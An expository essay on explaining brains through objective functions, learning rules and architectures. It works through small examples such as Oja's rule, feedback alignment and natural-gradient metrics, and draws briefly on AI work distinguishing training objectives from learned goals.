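# Explaining brains by objective functions they never compute

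## What objective functions, learning rules and architectures are

An objective function scores how well a system is doing. Engineers who build artificial neural networks choose an objective function and a procedure that adjusts the network to improve its score. In 2019 Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists explain brains in the same terms: the objective functions that learning improves, the learning rules that change the synapses (the junctions through which one neuron affects another), and the architecture, or how the neurons connect. The proposal is controversial largely because nobody can look up a brain's objective the way they can read an engineer's in a file. Its defenders think that an objective can explain a brain even if no neuron represents it. Some critics reply that observers read the objective into the brain, and others hold that only a history of selection could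 give a brain an objective.

Objective functions are attractive because they could answer "why" questions. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) sorts neuroscience models by whether each one addresses what happens, how it happens, or why it happens.

 

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, apply the same division to synapses. Many synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of the two neurons they connect fires first, and how much earlier. An exponential curve fitted to the measurements describes what happens, and a model of the calcium, ion channels and membrane voltages near the synapse describes how. Neither explains what the change is good for, which an objective function should do.

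### A network with two weights

An artificial neuron might have two inputs, the brightness of a light (x₁) and the strength of a smell (x₂), and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ correspond to the strengths of two synapses. Together they make up W, which is everything in this system that experience can change. The rest is the architecture, which consists of two inputs and one output that is their weighted sum.

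Suppose the output should match the amount of food nearby, and that only two situations ever occur. In one, the light has strength 1, there is no smell, and there are 3 units of food. In the other there is no light, the smell has strength 2, and there are 2 units of food. A natural objective function is then

F(W) = −½[(3 − w₁)² + (2 − 2w₂)²].

Each pair of round brackets contains an error, the food minus the output. Squaring makes errors in either direction count against the network. The minus sign makes higher scores better; without it, the function is called a loss or cost, and lower is better. F is −6.5 when both weights are zero and reaches its maximum, 0, at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. This objective requires a teacher who supplies the right answer. Other objectives use only a reward for doing well, or no feedback at all, as when a network learns the statistical structure of its inputs.

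The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise F fastest. At W = (0, 0) it is (3, 4), so a tiny increase in w₁ raises F by three times its own size, and a tiny increase in w₂ by four times. A step of one tenth of the gradient, to (0.3, 0.4), raises F from −6.5 to about −4.4.

"Fastest" here means the most gain for the distance travelled, so the gradient depends on how distance is measured. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a mountaineer who plots the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contour lines. This works on an accurate map but gives a different route on a sheared one. The mountaineer can check the map against real distances on the ground, but it is much less clear what would determine the right measure for synapses. If a change in w₂ counts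 for twice the distance of an equal change in w₁, the steepest direction in the example is (3, 1) instead of (3, 4), though both directions raise F. Surace and colleagues suggest that metabolic energy use might supply a measure, since a synapse may need more energy to raise its probability of releasing transmitter from 0.9 to 1.0 than from 0.5 to 0.6. Without some such constraint, we cannot predict from an objective how a brain will change, even if we assume that the brain takes the steepest path.

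A learning rule determines how the weights change with experience. One simple rule changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input that arrived through that weight. In the light situation the error is 3 and the input is 1, so w₁ changes by 3 times a small step size and w₂ doesn't change. In the smell situation the error is 2 and the input is 2, so w₂ changes by 4 times the same step size. The two changes add up to the step size times (3, 4), which is the ordinary gradient. But a rule can improve F without following the gradient. For small changes, Bredenberg and Savin give a condition that in effect requires the change to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the ordinary gradient. For example, raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.05 increases F from −6.5 to −6.41, even though lowering w₂ alone would reduce F.

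If the two weights are instead placed in series, a single input x passes through w₁ to a middle neuron and then through w₂ to the output, giving y = w₂w₁x. Learning is now harder, because whether strengthening w₁ helps depends on w₂. If w₂ is zero, changing w₁ does nothing, and if w₂ is negative, changing w₁ has the opposite effect from when w₂ is positive. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂ times x, so the first synapse would need information about the second to follow this gradient.

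Credit assignment is the problem of working out how each parameter should change for the whole system to improve. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to deciding which moves won or lost a game of chess. Standard artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which sends error gradients backwards through the entire network. The survey calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible".

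*Subjective functions* (2025) claims that improvement on an objective distinguishes learning from other kinds of change, which may be too strong. Bredenberg and Savin point to the Hopfield network, a model of memory that recovers a whole pattern from a fragment. Its learning is useful because it creates stable patterns of activity, and they do not describe it as directly improving an objective.

### Four relations between a system and an objective

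"The system optimizes F" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Suppose an engineer trains a model without gradients. A program tries weights near the current ones, computes F, and keeps the new weights if F has gone up. From (0, 0) it might try (0.5, 0), get −5.125 and keep it, then try (0.5, −0.5), get −7.625 and discard it. F is an evaluated objective here because its value is a number in the computer's memory, and that number determines whether the program keeps each setting. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines an "optimizer" as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

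A system can minimize an objective without computing it. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a program of a few lines that finds the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)². On each pass, the program computes this objective, computes its slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a small step against the slope. If the line that computes the objective is deleted, the program still arrives at 1.41421, because only the slope enters the update. The slope is an error signal, a quantity that determines how the system changes but is not the objective's value. Likewise, the rule that multiplied error by input uses the errors 3 and 2 but not the sum of their squares.

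A synapse may have even less information. Under Oja's rule (1982), a weight wᵢ grows in proportion to its input xᵢ times the neuron's output y, and shrinks in proportion to its own size times y². The change in wᵢ is therefore proportional to yxᵢ − y²wᵢ, and all of these quantities are available at the synapse. If a neuron has two inputs that always arrive together, as (1, 1) or equally often as (−1, −1), and its weights start at (1, 0), the second weight grows and the first shrinks until both settle at about 0.71. The variance of the output, a measure of how much it differs from one occasion to the next, doubles from 1 to 2, which is the highest variance possible for weights of the same overall length.

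This happens because the rule, as *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) recounts, comes from the gradient of the objective behind principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which data vary most. But nothing in the neuron holds the variance, because variance is a property of many outputs and the neuron produces them one at a time. The variance is an implicit objective, meaning that the learning rule improves it although nothing in the system holds its value.

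The distinction between learning rules that use error signals and those that don't is not perfectly sharp. Oja's rule can be rewritten as y(xᵢ − ywᵢ), where the term in brackets looks like an error because it is the input minus a reconstruction of it from the output. It seems right to say that there is no error signal if the cell strengthens the synapse by one process, weakens it by another, and has no quantity that corresponds to the bracketed term. But whether the cell works this way depends on its chemistry, and the equation is the same either way.

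An observer can describe a stone rolling down a hill as if it were minimizing its height. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the observer can also credit the stone with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Such descriptions are too easy to produce, because for anything a system does, some objective ranks exactly that behavior highest. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. The descriptions can also be poor predictors. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) observe in *Agents and Devices* that "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a falling stone traces a parabola, whereas Newton's physics predicts the path directly.

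Still, the stone's height really does fall, however anyone describes it, so one could ask why the stone doesn't belong with the synapse. Flint does count a ball in a valley as a (weak) optimizing system, since it reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push. One difference is that a tiny change to a robot's memory can give it a new target, while no comparably tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. It is less clear that this difference separates the ball from Oja's synapse, whose "target" is built into its chemistry. Another reply is that low places are good for the stone only because somebody chose to score it by height. A critic can then ask who decided that high variance is good for the neuron, and charge that a brain's objectives are observer-relative, meaning true of it only given the interests or descriptions of someone who studies it.

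### Why the thermostat is a hard case

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. The error signal fits this case best of the four relations, because the switch responds to the gap between the temperature and the setting, and nothing computes a score such as the gap squared. The thermostat adjusts the room and not its own parameters, so this is control without learning. Whether the thermostat therefore has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees is a separate question.

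Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of its behavior. He grants the thermostat a few belief-like states but calls it a degenerate case. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other sensors and controls, so hardly anything in the device makes its setting a setting for *temperature*. Orseau and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of simplicity. The thermostat can be described as a reactive device ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about the same length.

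In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose testing whether a system is an agent by asking whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A thermostat fails this test because, if its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would switch the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. However, designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test when taken together. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also classes the thermostat as a non-agent, because it merely compares the temperature with a setting.

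These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, since all are compatible with the fact that a gap between temperature and setting drives the switch. They differ over how much more a system needs before it has a goal, and Abel and colleagues argue that every answer depends on an observer's prior choices. Even a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which develops a mathematics of such as-if descriptions, also finds that a system rarely has only one reasonable description of this kind.

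### How a system came about and what it aims at now

As with the thermostat and its designers, the word "objective" tends to hide the difference between what explains a network's weights and what the network computes. Suppose the first two-weight network learns until its weights reach (3, 1), and we then switch learning off. The first weight is 3 rather than 7 because 3 maximizes F and the learning rule improved F. But the network now just adds three times the light to the smell. It contains no F, no error and no search, so if the food moves away from the light tomorrow, its outputs will stay the same.

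Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. Similarly, most image classifiers are optimized to reduce classification error but do not search for ways to reduce it. Other systems do have goals, but these differ from the objective that produced them. Evolution, to a first approximation, selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Yet it produced people who make plans, and some of them plan not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny, but it is enough to show that such a difference is possible.

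In AI, the corresponding terms are the training objective, which is the loss or reward engineers use to adjust a system's parameters, and the learned goal, which is an outcome the trained system itself steers towards. Kenton and colleagues apply their test for agency to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting policy generally doesn't count as one once its parameters stop changing. A brain's synapses, by contrast, keep changing, so an objective that explains how the brain came to be as it is may still be shaping it today, even if it isn't something the brain's owner wants.

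Can an objective that nothing represents, like the variance in Oja's neuron, explain why a brain is as it is? If so, is having that objective a fact about the brain, or only a useful way for people to describe it? And if a training objective explains how an AI system came to behave as it does, how much does that support the claim that the system now pursues that objective as its goal?

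## How a learning rule can improve a quantity that nothing computes

Improving an objective takes less information than computing it. Whether a small change to the weights improves the objective depends on the direction of the change, and a synapse can often change in the right direction using signals that don't include the objective's value. But a step that improves one objective also improves many others, which makes it harder to infer a brain's objective from its learning rules.

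### The condition for improvement

On a small enough scale, a smooth objective is close to a tilted plane. If ΔW is a small change to the weights and ∇F is the ordinary gradient of F, then

F(W + ΔW) ≈ F(W) + ΔWᵀ∇F.

The last term is the sum, over all the weights, of the change in each weight times the slope of F for that weight. This sum also equals the length of the change times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is positive when the angle is less than 90 degrees. This is how Bredenberg and Savin derive their condition for improvement. The condition doesn't depend on the value F(W), which cancels when the old score is subtracted from the new one.

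In the network that predicts food from light and smell, the gradient at (0, 0) was (3, 4). For the change (0.1, −0.05), the formula predicts a gain of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The true gain is 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 comes from the curvature of F. This effect grows with the square of the step's length. A step ten times as long in the same direction, (1, −0.5), leaves F unchanged, and a step twenty times as long lowers it from −6.5 to −8.5. So a step in a direction that initially raises F is sure to raise it only if the step is small enough.

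### Learning from an error without a loss

Suppose the loss on one example is ½(t − y)², where t is the target and y is the network's output. The derivative of this loss with respect to the output is −(t − y), which is the error with its sign reversed. This is why the rule for the food network didn't need the value of F. The loss would be a poor substitute for the error because errors of 2 and −2 both give a loss of 2, yet the output should rise when the error is 2 and fall when it is −2. Adding 1,000 to the loss on every example would change every value of the loss but not the learning rule.

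As the network with two weights in series showed, a synapse one layer further back also needs the strength of a later connection. The activity on either side of the synapse is available locally, and some other pathway could deliver the error, but Bredenberg and Savin point out that there is no evidence that the brain copies the strengths of forward connections into its feedback pathways. Neuroscientists call the need for this copying the weight transport problem. It is a serious obstacle to following the gradient, but it doesn't involve the value of the loss.

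### What Oja's rule improves

Written for all the weights at once, with w the list of weights and x the list of inputs, Oja's rule is

Δw = ηy(x − yw),

where η is a small learning rate. Liu and Liu (2022), in *Convergence of Oja's online principal component flow*, recount where it comes from. Start by adding ηyx to the weights, so that inputs that are active together with the output grow stronger. Left alone, the weights would grow without limit, so divide them by their new overall length. When η is small and the length is already 1, this division has almost the same effect as subtracting ηy²w. The subtraction is much easier for a neuron, since each synapse can perform it without information about the other weights.

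Suppose a neuron has two inputs. Half of the time, the first input is 2 or −2 and the second is 0. The other half of the time, the first is 0 and the second is 1.41 or −1.41. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The inputs are then uncorrelated and have variances of 2 and 1, so their covariance matrix C is diag(2, 1). The variance of the output is V = wᵀCw = 2w₁² + w₂². If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1, V is 1.36.

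Let η be 0.1. When the first input is active, the rule moves the weights to about (0.754, 0.685), which raises V to 1.60. When the second is active, it moves them to about (0.523, 0.858), and V falls to 1.28. The average of the two steps takes the weights to (0.638, 0.771), where V is about 1.41. So the rule lowers V half the time, but its average step raises V. The average step is about 71 degrees from the gradient of the variance. This is well away from the steepest direction, but because the angle is less than 90 degrees, a small step that way still increases the variance.

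Variance is not quite the right name for what the rule improves, however. If the weights start at (2, 0), V is 8, and the rule shrinks them towards (1, 0), where V is only 2. The quantity that never falls is the variance divided by the squared length of the weights, R = V/|w|². To prove this, replace the small steps by a continuous flow and average over the inputs, which gives

dw/dt = Cw − Vw.

The gradient of R is (2/|w|²)(Cw − Rw). The vector Cw − Rw is at right angles to w, because its inner product with w is V − R|w|², and that is zero by the definition of R. The flow differs from Cw − Rw only by a multiple of w, so the difference contributes nothing to the inner product between the flow and the gradient. What remains is

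dR/dt = (2/|w|²)|Cw − Rw|² ≥ 0.

R can't fall, since the right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number. R stops rising only when Cw is a multiple of w, which in the example means that the weights lie along one of the two axes. The weights can stay on the axis with the smaller variance, but the slightest disturbance sends them towards the other axis.

Meanwhile the squared length changes at the rate 2V(1 − |w|²), so weight vectors shorter than 1 grow and longer ones shrink. *Global Convergence of Oja's Component Flow for General Square Matrices* (2025) proves that this kind of settling is exponentially fast for a much wider class of matrices than covariance matrices. Liu and Liu prove convergence for a version of the rule with several neurons, each picking out a different direction in the data.

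The proof uses C, R and averages over many inputs, none of which is available at the synapse. We can therefore establish exactly what the rule improves while being certain that no part of the neuron holds that quantity.

Although Oja's rule comes from a gradient, it is not the ordinary gradient of any function. If a rule is the gradient of a smooth function, the effect of w₂ on the change in w₁ must equal the effect of w₁ on the change in w₂, because both are the same second derivative. Under the averaged rule, w₁ changes at the rate 2w₁ − (2w₁² + w₂²)w₁ and w₂ at the rate w₂ − (2w₁² + w₂²)w₂. At (0.6, 0.8), the derivative of w₁'s rate with respect to w₂ is −2w₁w₂ = −0.96, while the derivative of w₂'s rate with respect to w₁ is −4w₁w₂ = −1.92. The two differ because the rule adjusts the length of the weights as well as their direction. When the length is exactly 1, the rule does point along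 the gradient of R.

### Random feedback and random trials

Feedback alignment is an attempt to avoid the weight transport problem by sending the error back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. It is not obvious that this should work.

A network with two weights in series computes y = w₂w₁x, where the input x is always 1 and the output y should also be 1. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂. Feedback alignment instead uses the error times an arbitrary constant feedback weight, b, and still updates w₂ by the error times w₁. If b is 1 and the weights start at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −0.2, w₁ should fall because w₂ is negative, but the rule raises it, and the error grows from 1.02 to about 1.05. But because w₁ is positive, w₂ rises too. Once w₂ is also positive, the feedback pushes w₁ in the right direction, and the weights settle at about 1.37 and 0.73, whose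 product is 1. If b is −1 instead, both weights end up negative and the output is again correct, so in both cases w₂ ends up with the same sign as b.

Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, point out that feedback alignment is generally not the gradient of any function either. In the example, the two cross-derivatives at the starting weights differ (−0.1 and 1.04). Each synapse needs only its own activity and an error delivered through fixed wiring, and nothing computes the loss. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) claims more broadly that very generic rules combining two signals at each synapse can simulate gradient learning, if some process keeps the synapses stable.

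Weight perturbation, by contrast, needs a score but no error or feedback pathway for each neuron. It jitters all the weights at random, measures the change in F, and then adjusts each weight in proportion to its own jitter times that change. In the food network at (0, 0), suppose each weight moves up or down by 0.1. If both move up, F rises by 0.675, and if both move down, F falls by 0.725. If w₁ moves up and w₂ moves down, F falls by 0.125, and if w₁ moves down and w₂ moves up, F rises by 0.075. Multiplying each change in F by the jitters and averaging over the four cases gives (0.03, 0.04), which points exactly in the direction of the gradient.

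Although no part of this system has information about slopes, something must still compute F with and without the jitter and broadcast the difference to every synapse. F is therefore an evaluated objective here, as it was for the program that tried nearby weights and kept the good ones.

The drawback of weight perturbation is noise. When w₁ moves up, its own contribution to the score is 0.3, but the jitter in w₂ adds or subtracts 0.4 at the same time, and the rule can't separate the two effects when it updates w₁. With thousands of weights, each synapse's small effect is mixed with thousands of others. REINFORCE, a descendant of weight perturbation, uses random fluctuations in the activity of neurons instead of in their weights, and learns faster. Bredenberg and Savin report that its performance still decays rapidly as networks grow and as rewards arrive later. They also make clear that REINFORCE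 broadcasts the reward on a single trial, whereas its objective is the average reward over all trials. So even a rule that depends on a score may only ever have noisy samples of its objective's value.

### How many objectives one rule improves

Bredenberg and Savin prove that a learning rule that improves F also improves F³, e to the power F, and every other function that rises whenever F rises. So we can't tell these functions apart even if we know the rule exactly. Observing where learning ends up doesn't help either, because they all have the same best weights.

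One might reply that these are all the same objective in different units, since they rank every possible setting of the weights in the same order. But the ambiguity goes further. In the food network, F depends on the errors in the output. Consider a different objective, which depends on how far the weights are from (3, 1):

G(W) = −½[(3 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)²].

F and G rank networks differently. The weights (0, 1) score −4.5 on both, but the weights (3, −1) score −8 on F and −2 on G. Yet a network that follows the gradient of F also improves G at every moment, because the inner product of the two gradients, (3 − w₁)² + 4(1 − w₂)², is positive everywhere except at the shared maximum. The rule therefore determines which weights are best, but not how bad a faulty smell weight is compared with a faulty light weight.

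Real proposals in neuroscience overlap in similar ways. Some synapses appear to keep a neuron's excitation and inhibition in balance, so one could take balance to be their objective. Bredenberg and Savin discuss more recent theories in which the balance may be a by-product of learning to predict sensory input. Learning to model the causes of a stimulus, to preserve information about it, or to remove noise from it can also produce much the same changes at synapses, so one objective can "masquerade" as another. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that a plasticity rule is best understood in terms of a whole family of objectives, and that committing to one member reflects "the predilections of the theorist, not the system". This conclusion is a strong starting point for critics who regard a brain's objectives as observer-relative, though their case depends partly on how large the family is.

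### The choice of distance

One objective can also lead to many rules, as with the mountaineer's two maps. Surace and colleagues show that this happens even with one parameter. Suppose the cost is (x − 1)² and x starts at 2. After a tenth of a unit of time, gradient descent on x brings x to about 1.82, while gradient descent on the square root of x brings x to about 1.29. Both x and its square root are correct descriptions of the system, and x ends at 1 either way, but the two versions predict different learning curves.

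*Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons* (Kreutzer, Senn and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to measure the strength of a synapse. One uses the voltage the synapse produces on the dendrite, the branch where it sits, and the other uses the voltage that reaches the cell body. If half of the voltage is lost on the way, the slope of the cost is half as steep for the dendritic strength, so gradient descent changes that strength half as much as it would change the strength measured at the cell body. The loss along the branch then halves the effect again, so the cell body receives a quarter of the change that it would receive if the rule followed the gradient for the strength measured there. A remote synapse should instead change more, to make up for the loss.

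To fix this, they measure distance by how much the neuron's firing changes in response to its inputs, which gives the same result whichever strength one starts from. In a simulation with 100 inputs, a neuron using a learning rule based on this distance learned to match another neuron's firing rate faster than one using the ordinary gradient. The solution is elegant, but Surace and colleagues doubt that mathematical elegance would matter much in natural selection.

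A full description of distance for n parameters takes n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, each of which can vary with the current weights. That is 3 functions for two weights and 500,500 for a neuron with 1,000 synapses.

### Rewriting a rule as steepest ascent

Surace and colleagues derive a rule from an objective and a measure of distance. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) instead start with a rule that improves an objective and construct a measure of distance under which the rule follows the steepest path.

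The measure of distance, or metric, takes the form of a symmetric matrix M, and the squared length of a small change a is aᵀMa. This must be positive for every change other than zero, in which case mathematicians call M positive definite. The steepest way up F is then M⁻¹∇F, which Shoji and colleagues call the natural gradient. (Other writers reserve that name for the case where distance measures the change in a probability distribution, as in the rule of Kreutzer and colleagues.)

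Let g be the step that a rule takes, and suppose that it improves F, so that gᵀ∇F is positive. With D weights, choose D − 1 independent vectors uᵢ at right angles to g, and let

M = ∇F∇Fᵀ/(gᵀ∇F) + Σuᵢuᵢᵀ.

When we multiply g by M, every uᵢ term vanishes, leaving Mg = ∇F. Therefore g = M⁻¹∇F, which is the natural gradient. This construction requires only that gᵀ∇F be positive. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric that makes g the natural gradient has the same form as M.

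The theorem requires learning to be continuous or to proceed in small steps, and the steps must be smaller where the loss curves more sharply or where the rule is closer to a right angle with the gradient. For rules with random steps, the result applies to the average step. The loss may rise for a while, as long as it is always lower after some fixed period than at the start. For example, when Shoji and colleagues used feedback alignment to train a simple network to recognize handwritten digits, the loss sometimes rose from one step to the next, but its average over time fell.

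In such cases the theorem applies to the loss averaged over the period, not to the loss itself. This weakens the result, because the average at a given setting of the weights depends on the path the rule will take from there, so we can no longer specify the objective without the rule. Shoji and colleagues conjecture that any series of changes that brings overall improvement is natural gradient descent on some loss, but they haven't proved this in full generality.

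The same learning step can improve very different objectives, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a rule takes the step (1, 0), which raises w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. If one objective has gradient (1, 1) and another has gradient (1, −5), raising w₂ would improve the first and worsen the second. The step (1, 0) improves both, because its inner product with each gradient is 1.

For the gradient (1, 1), the construction gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + α), where α can be any positive number. For (1, −5), it gives rows (1, −5) and (−5, 25 + α). Multiplying either matrix by the step (1, 0) gives its first column, which is the gradient, as required. The step is therefore in the direction of steepest ascent for either objective, if we use that objective's matrix as the metric.

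The two metrics are not equally natural, however. The condition number of a metric is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Its square root tells us how much longer an ordinary step of length 1 counts in the most expensive direction than in the cheapest. If ψ is the angle between the step and the gradient, the lowest condition number that any suitable metric can have is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

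For (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees and the lowest condition number is about 5.8, at α = 2. For (1, −5), the angle is about 79 degrees and the lowest condition number is about 102, at α = 26. The second objective therefore needs a metric under which movement in one direction is about ten times as long as the same movement in another, compared with 2.4 times for the first. At 89 degrees the lowest condition number is about 13,000, and at 90 degrees no metric works.

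This suggests that we might prefer objectives that need little distortion. For Oja's rule, this preference sensibly favors the variance divided by squared length over the variance itself. At the weights (0.6, 0.8), treating the average step as steepest ascent requires a condition number of at least 34 for the variance, but only 1, which means no distortion, for the variance divided by squared length.

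The condition number depends on the coordinates we use for the weights. For any objective that the step improves, we could choose coordinates in which M is the ordinary measure of distance, and the condition number would fall to 1. Comparing 5.8 with 102 therefore assumes that w₁ and w₂ are the right quantities to measure, on the right scale. Surace and colleagues raised the question of which quantities and scale are right, and answering it would take biological evidence.

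Metrics that researchers build to fit a rule can still be useful. Liu and Liu construct a metric under which their version of Oja's rule is a gradient, and this helps them prove that the rule converges. But the formula for the metric contains the rule itself, so the metric can't explain why the neuron follows that rule and not another.

In a case closer to biology, *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) shows that a single rule based on spike timing is descent on one loss under the ordinary measure of distance and on a different loss under a measure suited to probabilities.

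The same form covers a wide range of other processes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes how a single natural-gradient update yields many familiar algorithms under different choices of loss and metric, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends a related scheme to natural selection. These results help compare methods, but because the form fits so many processes, the fit is not by itself strong evidence about what any one of them is for.

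### Rules that improve nothing, and objectives that fail

Not every rule improves some fixed objective, so the claim that a particular rule does isn't empty, but it is weak. If each synapse simply lost a small fraction of its strength every second until nothing was left, this rule would steadily improve an objective, the smallness of the weights. It would do so in a dying brain as well as in a healthy one.

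The claim isn't empty, because a rule that takes the weights around a loop and back to where they started can't raise any fixed function all the way around. The function would have to be higher at the end than at the start, but the weights are the same at both times, so its value must be the same too. Surace and colleagues accordingly note that systems that follow a gradient can't move in closed orbits, and changing the metric doesn't change this.

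Ninou and colleagues give an example of a learning rule that does go round. They take the network with two weights in series, whose product should equal a target, and reverse the sign of the gradient rule for the second weight. If the target is 1 and e = 1 − w₂w₁ is the error, the weights follow

dw₁/dt = w₂e and dw₂/dt = −w₁e.

Under this rule, the contributions of the two weights to the sum w₁² + w₂² cancel, so the sum never changes and the weights stay on a circle around zero. If they start at (0.3, 0.4), their product can never exceed 0.125, so the error can never reach zero. The weights circle forever while the loss rises and falls. If they start at (0, 2) instead, they move along a larger circle to about (0.52, 1.93), where the product is 1 and learning stops, and the loss falls the whole way. Whether the rule improves the loss thus depends on where the weights start, and no fixed function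 rises along all of the rule's paths.

The circling rule improves no fixed objective, but it can improve one that changes with time. Shoji and colleagues also allow such losses, by treating time as one more parameter. If we place no restriction on how the objective may change, elapsed time counts as an objective, and it increases whatever the weights do.

Reversed signs matter for real brains, because some synapses strengthen under conditions in which others weaken. Ninou and colleagues show that a common form of learning in networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons follows an ordinary gradient only if the inhibitory neurons receive no input from outside the network. A rule that doesn't follow an ordinary gradient can still improve some quantity, as Oja's rule does.

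In their simulations, reversing the rule in enough neurons of one layer could make the weights change chaotically and ruin performance. But in a network with 1,010 adjustable parameters, reversing the rule for a single weight made learning faster than gradient descent, apparently because a brief rise in the loss can carry the weights past a point where they would have stalled. They didn't see endless circling in larger networks where only a minority of output synapses had reversed rules, but they can't exclude it.

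A claim about a particular objective is much easier to refute than the claim that some objective exists. If someone proposes an objective before observing any steps, a single step such as (1, 0) refutes it if the gradient of the objective points even slightly to the left. Half of all possible gradient directions fail this test, and steps observed at other weights can rule out more proposals. For example, the proposal that Oja's neuron maximizes its output variance fails when the weights start at (2, 0), because the variance then drops. No starting point contradicts the proposal that the neuron maximizes variance for a given length of weights.

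A theory that also specifies the metric in advance is easier to refute, because it predicts the exact path of the weights and not just that they will move uphill. One such theory is that Oja's rule is a gradient under the ordinary measure of distance, and the values −0.96 and −1.92 refute it. These checks take a few lines of algebra for a mathematical rule, but in a brain, researchers would have to estimate both the synaptic changes and the gradient from experiments.

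## The case for explaining brains by what they optimize

Physicists often describe the laws of physics as minimizing a quantity called action, and biologists describe evolution as optimizing fitness. If brains optimize only in this sense, the claim that they optimize isn't much of a discovery. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, give both examples before explaining their stronger claim about brains.

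They propose three hypotheses. The first is that the brain optimizes cost functions, meaning that neurons in a brain area change their properties, such as the strengths of their synapses, and so get better at whatever the cost function defines as their role. The second is that these cost functions differ between areas and change as the animal develops. The third is that optimization takes place within an architecture whose specialized parts suit particular problems, such as holding something in short-term memory.

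The hypothesis about cost functions has two main claims. The first is that the brain has powerful mechanisms for credit assignment, which change each neuron in a many-layered network in ways that serve the whole network. The second is that the brain also has mechanisms that specify which cost functions its networks optimize, and that evolution has matched these cost functions to the animal's needs. A falling stone has neither kind of mechanism, and neither does Oja's neuron, at least on its own. Marblestone and colleagues accept that some rules like Oja's can be viewed as minimizing a cost, the error in reconstructing the inputs, but they think such local learning is probably too weak to account for what brains learn.

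Marblestone, Wayne and Kording expect the brain to generate many cost functions internally. A face area might begin with a crude heuristic, such as looking for two dots above a line, and later learn to tell expressions apart using error signals from areas that process social rewards. A duckling imprints on its parent, forming a template that it then uses to set targets for learning other skills. In these cases some part of the brain would compute the cost, so an experimenter could hope to find it.

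### Objectives, learning rules and architectures as explanations

Richards, Kording and colleagues make a broader proposal in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They begin with the limits of an older method, in which researchers record from neurons, work out what each one computes, and assemble the results into a model of the circuit. This method has worked for the circuits that generate rhythmic movements, the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns, and motion detection in the retina. It has worked less well in the neocortex and hippocampus, where many neurons' responses can't be described briefly. Recording from more neurons may only add to the list of responses without explaining them.

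Artificial networks present a similar difficulty. Engineers can read every weight in a large network and still be unable to describe briefly what each unit does, but they can state the network's objective function, learning rule and architecture fairly compactly. Richards and colleagues propose that neuroscientists look for the same three things in the brain.

In the network that predicts food from light and smell, the objective explains why the weights end up at (3, 1). The learning rule explains the path they take, including why the smell weight stays the same when there is no smell. The architecture explains what the network can't learn. If food appeared only when light and smell were both present, no weighted sum of the two could predict it, because both weights would have to be zero to get the single cues right.

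In larger networks, the architecture also makes some things easier to learn than others. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, which helps it recognize an object that has moved. Richards and colleagues stress that no learning algorithm does well on every possible problem, so they expect a brain's architecture to suit the tasks that matter to its species. They compare learning rules by how far their weight changes depart from the gradient on average (bias) and how much those changes vary from trial to trial (variance). Weight perturbation has little bias but high variance, whereas feedback alignment is biased but has much lower variance.

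### Objectives that researchers have to infer

Richards and colleagues allow that a brain's objective functions may not be directly observable. An objective may exist only implicitly, in the rules by which synapses change, and researchers would then have to infer it. This view is coherent, as Oja's rule shows, and it differs from the view that neural modules compute cost functions.

*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021) describes the usual approach, which is to guess what a circuit does, write the guess as an objective, and compare a model that maximizes it with recordings from the circuit. In practice, however, it has remained difficult to establish this way which function, if any, a real circuit performs, partly because of the overlap between objectives that Bredenberg and Savin describe.

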